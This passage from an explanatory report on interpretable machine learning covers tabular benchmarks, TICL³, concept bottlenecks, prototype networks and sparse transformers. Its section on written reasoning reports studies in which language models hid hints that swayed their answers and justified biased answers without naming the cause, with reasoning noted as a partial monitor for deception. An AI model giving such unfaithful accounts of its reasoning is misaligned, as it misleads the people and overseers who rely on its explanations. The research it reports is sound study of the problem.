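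*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out an exception to the theory. If a complicated function determines every outcome without noise, a simple model may do much worse than a complex one. The result of a chess endgame, for example, follows exactly from the position of the pieces, but no short table of points could predict it well.

Real data can also produce a Rashomon set without simple models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared several model families on California house prices and kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. All sixteen models that qualified were boosted trees. On a wine-quality dataset, only forests and boosted trees qualified.

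The definition measures the margin from L(f*), the error of the best model in F. If someone adds a more accurate kind of model to F, L(f*) falls, and models that were within the margin can drop out. The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model can therefore rise even though the interpretable models are as good as before.

### Comparisons across many datasets

In the largest study of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues made more than 700,000 training runs on 216 real datasets. They compared nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, counting a family of methods twice if it does both. For numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression were the most accurate, and features of the dataset, such as how linear it was, helped to predict which method would do best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no stable ranking emerged, and the features of the dataset were no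 useful guide to the best method. The study included no black boxes, so its results can help a team choose among interpretable models but don't show how much accuracy the team would give up by using one.

Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models with black boxes in 2025. Billa and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

*TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark, now allows a wider comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51, removing duplicates, tables with quality problems and data generated from a formula. The remaining datasets have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. For methods with adjustable settings, the researchers try the default and 200 random combinations, and can average the predictions of several good combinations (ensembling).

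TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. The ratings of two methods, A and B, predict how often A will beat B:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Erickson and colleagues set a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) reproduces the full ranking of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026. Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model, ranked first. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the rest without further training. CatBoost, in the second row below, builds boosted trees. The last three columns give the average gap between a method's error and the best method's error on each dataset.

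| Method | Elo | Gap, all datasets | Gap, classification | Gap, regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,400 | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. If one method classified 85.1% of people correctly on every dataset and another classified 85.0%, the first would have a far higher rating, although a lender would hardly notice the difference. By the Elo formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The other columns show that CatBoost's lead over the EBM is also much smaller in size than Kumo-Tabular's. CatBoost's average gap is about 4 percentage points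 below the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's is 16 points below.

The gap between the EBM and CatBoost is smaller in classification, which includes most decisions about individuals, than in regression. Part of the EBM's overall deficit also comes from tuning. With default settings, it scores 1,192, close to two other popular boosted-tree programs, LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209), but well below CatBoost (1,361).

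The ensembled EBM may be harder to interpret than a single one, because an average of several additive models is additive if the program averages their scores but not if it averages their probabilities. Tuning without ensembling gives a rating of 1,220, which may be a fairer figure for a team that wants one set of curves.

### TICL³: a linear formula for each person

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model and still produce a readable calculation. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduce a method called TICL³. It uses an existing foundation model, TabICLv2, to build a separate linear formula for each person:

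1. TabICLv2 processes the labelled rows and produces two things for each: a predicted probability, and a *representation*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar rows. The program works in five batches, so that TabICLv2 does not receive a row's own label when it processes that row.
2. The program fits one linear model, shared by everybody, to TabICLv2's predicted probabilities.
3. For a new applicant, it finds the 400 labelled rows whose representations are most similar to the applicant's and gives the closest ones more weight.
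4. It fits a second linear model to the differences that remain between the shared model and TabICLv2 on those 400 rows.
5. It adds the weights of the two models together and calculates the applicant's score from the result.

Each feature then has a contribution that anybody can check:

contribution = (applicant's value − average value) × (shared weight + local weight)

These contributions and a starting value add up exactly to the score. TabICLv2 supplies the targets and the comparison rows, but the linear formula makes the prediction.

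Eisenberg and colleagues tested the method on four collections totaling 386 classification datasets, some of which may appear in more than one collection. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions for TICL³ and four of the methods they compared it with.

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
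| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM trails TabICLv2 by between 1.4 and 5.1 percentage points. It is at most 2 points behind CatBoost, and very slightly ahead of it on BeyondArena. TICL³ closes half of the gap between the EBM and TabICLv2 on CC-18, slightly more than half on BeyondArena, about three quarters on TALENT and four fifths on TabArena-Lite. It also beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 comparisons. On 119 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the EBM did worse, as it does on TabArena. Its error was about 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's.

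Several choices in the study affect these figures. Eisenberg and colleagues tuned none of the methods and ran the EBM without terms for pairs of features, which usually improve its predictions. The software also replaced categories with numbers. If "rents" is 1, "owns" is 2 and "lives with family" is 3, logistic regression has to treat the three categories as increasing amounts of a single quantity. An analyst would normally give each category its own column, so the results for logistic regression are probably too low.

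The researchers also used at most 1,600 training rows from each dataset. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that foundation models are particularly strong on small tables, so this cap may exaggerate the models' lead. The cap cannot explain the whole lead, because foundation models also lead on TabArena, where many datasets are much larger.

### What TICL³'s explanations leave out

The contributions describe only the last step of the calculation, not how TabICLv2 chose the 400 comparison rows or how those rows produced the weights. A feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced both steps. The contributions add up to the linear score, not the final probability, because the program then cuts off values below 0 or above 1 and rescales the rest.

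This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose the formula subtracts 0.10 for each missed payment, and a refused applicant asks what would have happened with one fewer. The applicant's representation would have been different, so TICL³ might have chosen other comparison rows and calculated other weights, and the score might not have risen by 0.10. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a small change in a person's data can shift the explanation substantially. To answer the applicant, the lender has to run the whole system again, as it would with a black box.

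An auditor faces a similar problem. The model shared by everyone is easy to inspect, but it is not accurate enough alone. On ten datasets, it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 89.9% with the local corrections. Much of the system's accuracy therefore comes from formulas that each apply to only one person.

The study also tested whether the explanations identified the right features, using artificial data in which the researchers knew which features determined each outcome. Each method could select as many features as were truly relevant. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the relevant features and includes fewer others. TICL³ averaged 0.54 and the EBM 0.46. LIME, applied to TabICLv2 after training, averaged 0.71, though much of its lead came from one of the four tasks. A formula that exactly produces a model's prediction can therefore still describe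 the data less accurately than a post-hoc explanation.

A faster version of TICL³ fits a limited number of local models in advance and blends them for each person. It is almost as accurate as the full version, but on real data it gave every feature a weight of zero in 43.8% of cases, so those explanations were empty. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to save computing time, not as an equally good source of explanations.

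TICL³ is only partly interpretable by this report's definition, because a person can follow the final sum but not the choice of weights. Unlike TICL³, the conditionally additive models described earlier use a black box only during training.

### Does the claim still hold?

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for classification when a good additive model is compared with boosted trees. Without tuning, the EBM was within 2 percentage points of CatBoost on all four collections. With tuning, CatBoost beats the EBM more often than not, but by a modest margin. The EBM's deficit on numerical predictions is too large to ignore.

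The evidence is weaker for the simplest models, which Rudin's claim also covers. Logistic regression scored 4.4 to 8.5 points below CatBoost. The coding of categories explains some of the gap, and Rudin would object that nobody improved the features after seeing the first results. That objection is fair, because her claim is about projects in which people do this, but it also means that no benchmark with fixed tables can confirm her claim. Its support comes from individual projects such as the one in New York.

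The claim fails on standard benchmarks when interpretable models are compared with foundation models. A deficit of 1.4 to 5.1 points means 14 to 51 more wrong predictions per thousand people. The true deficit may be larger, because the TICL³ study did not compare the EBM with the strongest models of October 2026. TabICLv2 had an Elo of 1,561 on TabArena that month, almost 400 points below Kumo-Tabular. Rudin wrote in 2018, before these models existed, and compared interpretable models with the black boxes of the time.

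Lenders and social services may not see the full difference in accuracy, because their data change over time. A lender trains on past applicants and scores future ones, whereas TabArena splits its datasets at random. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which develops the foundation model of that name, presents the model as the best overall on a more varied benchmark. But tuned conventional neural networks did better on very large tables and where the test cases came later than the training cases or belonged to new groups, such as another hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Those networks are black boxes too, so this result narrows the lead of foundation models but doesn't show that an interpretable model would win.

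The second reason is noise in the data. Cheng and colleagues trained their foundation model on artificial tables and discarded those whose outcomes were too hard to predict, so they warn that it may do less well on real data with weak signals. The theory of Rashomon sets suggests that simple models should compete best on such data. Nobody has yet tested directly whether interpretable models lose less accuracy relative to a foundation model as noise increases.

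### Choosing a model

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between datasets that a team has to measure it on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a small decision tree and adding complexity gradually. It cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. For the lender, this first model, the *baseline*, could be a points table with five features, tested on the most recent year of loans.

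The team then trains several interpretable models on the same data. For yes-or-no decisions, it should try more than one model family, because Billa and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which would do best. A tuned EBM, a scoring system and an optimal tree would be reasonable choices. If the EBM does no better than the scoring system, the team can keep the scoring system.

The team next trains a *challenger model*, a black box for comparison that it may not intend to use. A foundation model is convenient for this because it needs no tuning. In the TICL³ study, TabICLv2 took about six seconds on an average dataset, including its predictions. A tuned boosted-tree model is a useful second challenger, particularly for large tables.

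The difference in accuracy should be expressed in wrong decisions, because a difference in Elo or ROC-AUC means little to the people who have to approve the system. Suppose the EBM is wrong about 320 of 2,000 test applicants and the challenger about 290. The challenger corrects 90 of the EBM's errors and makes 60 new ones. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of cases that only one model gets right, √(90 + 60) ≈ 12. The challenger therefore makes 30 fewer errors, with a 95% range of about 6 to 54. For 10,000 applicants a year, this means about 150 fewer errors, with a range of 30 to 270.

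The total should be split into the number of people wrongly refused and the number of loans not repaid, since these errors harm different parties. The lender can only estimate the first number because it does not know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

The lender should examine the 90 corrected cases before deciding. If most of them are renters with low incomes, the EBM may lack a term for housing and income together, and adding it could recover much of the difference. The lender can use a challenger in this way to find features for the EBM. The cases may also show that the challenger's advantage comes from a flaw in the data. If the challenger relies on a column that staff fill in only after a borrower has defaulted, its advantage will disappear when the lender uses it on new applicants.

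When several interpretable models are within the chosen margin, the team can choose among them on other grounds. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 versions of an EBM that predicted bicycle rentals about equally well. The versions differed in which features they left out, how many feature pairs they included, how finely they divided each curve and whether some curves were restricted to only rising or only falling. In an experiment with 108 people, the researchers adjusted the version to each user in one group but not in a control group. Users in the first group ended up with different versions, but they neither learned significantly more from the model than the control group nor felt they understood it significantly better.

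The lender probably has better criteria than personal taste. It could require that another missed payment never raises a score, exclude features it cannot explain to applicants, and prefer the version with the smallest unjustified difference between groups.

New software makes it easier to find the alternatives. Listing the whole Rashomon set used to take enormous amounts of memory and time, even for small decision trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that regularly finds almost all of the set with a small fraction of those resources. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search to several families of models at once. A team that compares many models on the same test data will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, so it should set some data aside for a final check.

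Comparing equally accurate models can also identify people for whom the choice of model matters. If an applicant passes under 27 of 50 such models and fails under the other 23, the outcome depends as much on the lender's choice of model as on the applicant's record. Such cases are good candidates for a human decision.

Finally, the team records the reasons for its choice. The record should list the candidates, the effort spent tuning each, and the difference in wrong decisions with its range. If the team chooses the challenger, it should also explain why the interpretable models could not be improved further and how staff will explain individual results. The record should also include the challenger's version and date. TabICLv2 came out in February 2026, and by October fifteen entries ranked above it on TabArena, so a comparison from early that year may already understate how much accuracy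 the lender gives up by using an interpretable model.

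## Can systems for images and text be interpretable by design?

Every model compared so far takes a table with named columns as input. Organisations also make decisions using images and text, such as hospital X-rays, social services case notes, and letters to lenders in which applicants explain why they missed payments.

### Why pixels and words are harder than tables

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. Models that treat each feature separately can therefore compete on tables. In a photograph, however, most of the information is in the arrangement of the pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an additive model would learn a curve for each of them. The curve for the redness of one pixel would be meaningless, because that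 pixel can show a beak in one photograph and a leaf in the next.

Counting words gives a table with readable columns but loses the word order. "The bank was wrong and I was not" and "I was wrong and the bank was not" contain the same words, so a points table that used word counts would give them the same score.

Deep networks handle images and text by combining neighbouring pixels or words over many layers. They also tend to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. One neuron then takes part in representing several unrelated concepts, and nobody can say what it stands for. So the ICO and the Turing had good reason in 2020 to expect the best image and speech systems to be opaque. Researchers have since built networks with readable parts, but in most of them a person can follow only the last steps of the calculation.

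### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts named human concepts and then computes its result from them. They tested the model on knee X-rays, using clinical findings such as bone spurs as concepts, and on photographs of birds, using attributes such as wing colour. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and improved when a person corrected the concepts it had predicted wrongly.

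In symbols, a network g turns the input x into concept scores c = g(x), and a simple function f, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a result y = f(c). Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small example that tells apart two species of sparrow:

1. A pretrained network turns the photograph into a list of numbers.
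2. Six detectors use this list to decide which of six concepts are present, such as a striped chest, a warm-coloured chest or a white throat.
3. A logistic regression adds up the weights of the concepts and picks the species.
4. A person can compare the concepts with the photograph, switch a wrong one on or off, and see the new result.

In an invented example, the regression adds 2 points for a striped chest and 1 for a white throat, and subtracts 2 for a warm-coloured chest. It predicts a Savannah sparrow if the total is positive and a Le Conte's sparrow otherwise. If the detectors find a white throat and a warm-coloured chest but miss the stripes, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. Someone who sees the stripes can switch that concept on, which raises the total to 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and changes the prediction to Savannah sparrow.

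Most of the work is in the labelling. Training the detectors required 28,470 labelled concept values, while fitting the regression required 51 photographs. The finished model classified 81.4% of the test photographs correctly.

Bogani and colleagues then tested whether such a model helps people decide. They also built one that sorts emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They recruited 705 people, who each classified ten sparrows or ten emails. The model was right about eight of the ten. The table shows how often people were right with different kinds of help.

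| Help from the model | Sparrows | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Its answer only | 79% | 81% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

With the sparrows, people did significantly better than unaided only when they could see the concepts. But the gain over seeing the answer alone was too small to be statistically reliable, and their 83% was barely above the 80% the model achieved by itself on the same pictures.

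People used the corrections sensibly but not often. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding those who never did raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but the people who changed concepts may simply have been more motivated.

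Poor labels can also undermine the design. The labels on the bird photographs describe the species and not the individual picture, so a bird photographed from behind may still be labelled as having a striped breast. Bogani and colleagues kept such pictures out of the experiment, but a network trained on them could learn to recognise the species first and then predict the stripes that species usually has, which is the reverse of what a concept bottleneck is supposed to do.

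### Leakage

A concept bottleneck *leaks* when its concept scores carry information about the result that the concepts themselves do not contain. This can happen because the scores are often probabilities, and small differences between them can encode extra information. For example, if two bird species have equally striped chests and the whole network is trained at once, it may learn to give one species a stripe score of 0.7 and the other 0.9 so that the final step can distinguish them. The explanation would then be "striped chest" for both birds, although the model used other information to tell them apart.

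Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A person who changes 0.7 to 1 to indicate that the stripes are there also erases the hidden signal. Correcting only some concepts can make the result worse, a problem that *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) addresses.

Researchers measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two such measures to four designs. *Concept-task leakage* is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the result than its true value does. *Interconcept leakage* is the extra information that one predicted concept gives about another, compared with what the true values reveal about one another. Both are zero when the predictions contain no information beyond the concepts.

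| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's low leakage scores are misleading. It predicts the result from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions do not depend on extra information hidden in the concepts. A low leakage score is reassuring only if someone has also checked that the model uses its concepts. Each design was trained only once, so small differences in the scores mean little.

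*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses two more direct tests. One scrambles the concepts so that their names no longer match their contents. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing, or 10% accuracy on a benchmark with ten classes. The other replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something besides the concepts.

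The paper's new model passed both tests, but the label-free concept bottleneck, an older model from 2023, leaked strongly. The older model saves the cost of human labels by taking its concept scores from a network that matches images with text, and its final step predicts the class from the exact size of those scores. Obtaining concepts this way may therefore sacrifice some of the faithfulness that justified the design.

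The oldest remedy is to train the two parts separately. If the final step learns from true concept values, its training cannot cause the detectors to encode hidden information. Bogani and colleagues trained their models this way. But separate training can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the strict bottleneck discards useful information that no concept covers. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), some models therefore include a separate channel for all other information, trained to contain nothing about the named concepts. The information in this channel remains unexplained, but a user can see how much the result depends on it.

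The position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage. Tolerating leakage may be reasonable in a system that sorts wildlife photographs, where a few more correct answers may matter more than the reasons. It is much harder to justify in a decision about a person, because the concepts given in the explanation would be only part of the reason.

### Prototype networks

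Some image models need no named concepts. A *prototype network* applies the nearest-case idea to pieces of a picture. During training, it stores a set of prototypes, typically small patches of training images. For a new image, it finds the patch that best matches each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. The result resembles a points table in which each row is a resemblance. For example, one row might add 4 points because this bird's head looks like the head of a bird in a training image.

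The explanation depends on how the network measures similarity. The network compares lists of internal numbers rather than the pictures people see, so a head may match a prototype because of its shape, its colour or a blurred background. Someone looking at the two patches has to guess which of these caused the match.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists several attempts to deal with this. Nauta and colleagues examined why a model considers two patches similar, and Ma and colleagues tried to illustrate each prototype with several training examples instead of one. Kim and colleagues developed HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people. In their 2022 experiments, people tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong.

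A more recent paper, *DisParQ* (2026), tested whether the matched parts form a recognisable group by showing 120 people sets of patches that a model treats as one part. The researchers picked the prototypes from among the four most important ones for randomly chosen images, so they did not select the most convincing cases. On photographs of cars, people rated the new method's parts significantly higher than those of one of the two competing methods. On a more varied collection of objects, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings. People also had to find the same part in a new image, choosing from four marked regions or "none of the above". This is a stricter test, because a person can find patches similar without knowing what the model will match next.

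*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that lets users repair the prototypes. They look at patches that the model has grouped together, say whether the group is inconsistent and, if it is, choose how to split it. Because checking every prototype would take too long, the program selects those whose patches differ most. The researchers tried the method with 54 people on photographs of birds, cars and pets.

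Prototypes suit objects with distinct parts that anyone can see. They are less promising where the evidence is subtle, as in many medical scans, because a patient can't judge whether two grey patches look alike, and a doctor may compare them using different features from those the network uses.

### Turning documents into named features

For text, a team can use a language model to fill in a table and let an interpretable model make the decision. The lender could do this with its applicants' letters:

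1. Staff write questions with clear answers, such as "Does the letter report a job loss in the past year?"
2. A language model reads each letter, answers "yes", "no" or "not stated", and copies out the passage that supports its answer.
3. Staff read a sample of the letters themselves and rewrite any question that the model often gets wrong.
4. The lender trains a points table or an additive model on the answers, together with ordinary features such as missed payments.
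5. A refused applicant sees the answers and can correct them.

This is a concept bottleneck for documents. It uses plain answers instead of scores, which leaves less room for leakage, and the applicant can compare each answer with the letter.

The email classifier of Bogani and colleagues comes close to this design. A pretrained network and six detectors identify six features, such as time pressure, a reply request or a warning about a problem, and a logistic regression uses them to classify the email as fraudulent or not. The system classified 92.3% of test emails correctly. In the regression's training data, 366 of 551 emails were fraudulent, so if the test emails had the same mix, labelling every email fraudulent would have been right about 66% of the time. The six readable features therefore contain most of the information needed. But the study does not compare the classifier with a black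 box that reads the whole email, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by using only six features.

Nobody can follow how the language model decides that a letter reports a job loss, but anyone can read the letter and check whether it does. Questions of judgement, such as "Does the applicant sound unreliable?", can't be checked this way because no passage settles the answer. The language model might be responding to spelling or dialect, which can be proxies for education or ethnicity. The points table would then show a deduction for unreliability, a readable feature that hides the discrimination.

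People also find vague features hard to correct. Whether an email conveys time pressure is more debatable than whether a bird has stripes. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong, a smaller share than in the sparrow study, and the changes did not make their answers more accurate.

A lender that uses this design should stay on one version of the language model and repeat the check in step 3 whenever it switches versions. A new version may answer the same questions about a letter differently, which would change the letter's score even though the points table is the same.

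### A language model with a concept layer

The hybrid pipeline keeps the language model out of the final decision, but some researchers want the language model itself to be interpretable. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a model with eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company presents it as the first inherently interpretable language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

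They first needed a list of concepts. Their annotation system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of training text. Most of the concepts are topics, such as "academic and commercial publishing".

The model has an extra layer just before it chooses a token. The layer splits the network's internal representation into parts, so that each possible token gets a score of

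named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from the list, and the model learns the unnamed ones during training. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. Because the score is an exact sum, a user can see how much each concept added, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

Leakage is a risk here too, because training could make the named concepts carry other information. Madsen and colleagues therefore replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones early in training. They gradually reduced the share replaced to half and later to zero, since no labels are available when people use the model.

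The extra layer is less strict than Koh's bottleneck. The remainder contains whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts always add up to the network's original representation, and unexplained information can still reach the result. The training program randomly drops the remainder to discourage this. Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions, but this includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 unit, unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the share would be 90%, although only a tenth of the score would have a human explanation. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts also grew when the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

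The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The tests differ between the columns, and the scores are averages in per cent.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

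Steerling-8B is 8.4 points behind LLaMA3 8B in the first column and 21.8 points behind in the second. Interpretability could explain these gaps, but so could computing power, since the developers of the other models used 2 to 16 times as much. To isolate the effect of interpretability, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as the model grows. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company that builds Steerling-8B, and it has not been tested on a larger model.

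The sum also gives users only a limited explanation. It shows how the active concepts led to the choice of a token, but the billions of parameters that activated those concepts remain a black box. TICL³ has the same limitation. If a model of this kind wrote "refuse" at the end of a loan assessment, the concepts might be "consumer credit" and "late payment", which would describe what the text is about but not explain why this applicant was refused.

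### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. The *transformer*, the design behind most language models, normally connects each neuron to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all of these connections have zero weight (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

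Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and for each task searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They call this part a *circuit*. To test whether a neuron mattered, they froze it at its average value and measured the effect. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal overall capability.

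In one task, the model must close a quoted string in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model can still do the task when the researchers remove everything except this circuit, but it fails when they remove only the circuit.

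Another circuit decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tested this, the model made the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism, because an explanation that was merely plausible would not usually predict a new error.

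Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable ones. They have also had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

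A successor by Drori (2026) combines a sparse core with an ordinary output stage and preserves more of the capability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of both sparse models a person could understand. Their method takes one weight at a time:

1. The program sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
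2. A language model writes a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking".
3. The program restores the weight only where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%.
4. It repeats the test on ten new pieces of text.

Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another small ordinary model. Sparsity helps, but about 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

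Models that complete short pieces of code or simple stories are far from being able to assess a case file. For now they are useful mainly for research into how networks compute.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender could ask such a model to assess an application and then send the applicant the reasoning. This would read like a complete rationale explanation, but it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its assessment. Researchers have tested faithfulness mainly by planting hints in prompts and checking whether the written reasoning mentions them.

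In a typical test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C only when given the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justified biased answers without mentioning what had biased them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models trained specifically to reason mentioned their use of hints less than 20% of the time.

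These models still do better than models without such training, though the results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's written reasoning can therefore look very reliable in one test even if it omits nearly all the hints in another.

Researchers also edit the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, added mistakes and reworded it, and observed whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted error, the written steps probably did not produce it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a similar method and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. A model can answer an easy question without intermediate steps but may need to write down the stages of a long calculation.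 Even when the steps are necessary, they may not be the whole cause of the answer.

Written reasoning can still help people notice problems. OpenAI considers it informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on it "a brittle strategy". In a loan decision, the reasoning might correctly cite three missed payments but omit that the applicant's postcode also affected the answer.

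## How are explanations extracted, and when can they be trusted?

A lender that uses a points table can take the explanation directly from the calculation. If three missed payments took 45 points off an applicant's score, the lender can state that in the refusal letter. A decision tree is almost as easy to read. The ICO's *Task 3*, the part of the British guidance on building a system, counts each question in a tree as a reason, so staff follow the applicant's path through the tree and list the answers.

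Even copying an explanation requires choosing a comparison. The three missed payments lower the score by 45 points compared with an applicant who has none. If the average applicant has 0.4 missed payments, they lower it by only 39 points compared with the average (15 × (3 − 0.4)). Both figures are correct, so the letter has to make clear which comparison it uses.

People can't read the reason for an output directly from a model that combines a thousand decision trees, so a separate program has to estimate it. The ICO warns that these estimates are often imperfect and that relying on them too heavily may mislead people.

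### Surrogate models and LIME

A *surrogate model* is an interpretable model trained to imitate a black box. It learns from the usual records, with the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes. If a small tree reproduces 94% of the decisions, the lender can read it as a global explanation. The tree is wrong about the other 6%, which was Rudin's objection, and its reasons may be wrong for many more people. In a city where income and postcode are correlated, a tree that uses income can reproduce the refusals of a black box that relies on postcode.

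LIME builds a surrogate for one person at a time:

1. It creates several thousand variations of the applicant's record by changing the features at random.
2. It runs the black box on each variation.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are close to the real record.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the black box's outputs and reports the weights as the explanation.

In symbols, with z for a variation and f for the black box, LIME chooses a starting value a and weights w_j that minimise

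Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − a − Σ w_j z_j)²

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. Each weight is a slope, which estimates how fast the output changes near this applicant as one feature changes.

The straight-line formula can fit badly even close to the applicant. Patel measured the local R², the share of the variation in the black box's nearby outputs that LIME's formula reproduces. The median was 0.545, and one in five explanations had an R² below 0.5. LIME's default setting, which sorts the values of each numeric feature into four groups before fitting, raised the median to about 0.62. But the weights then describe membership in an age group, for example, rather than age itself.

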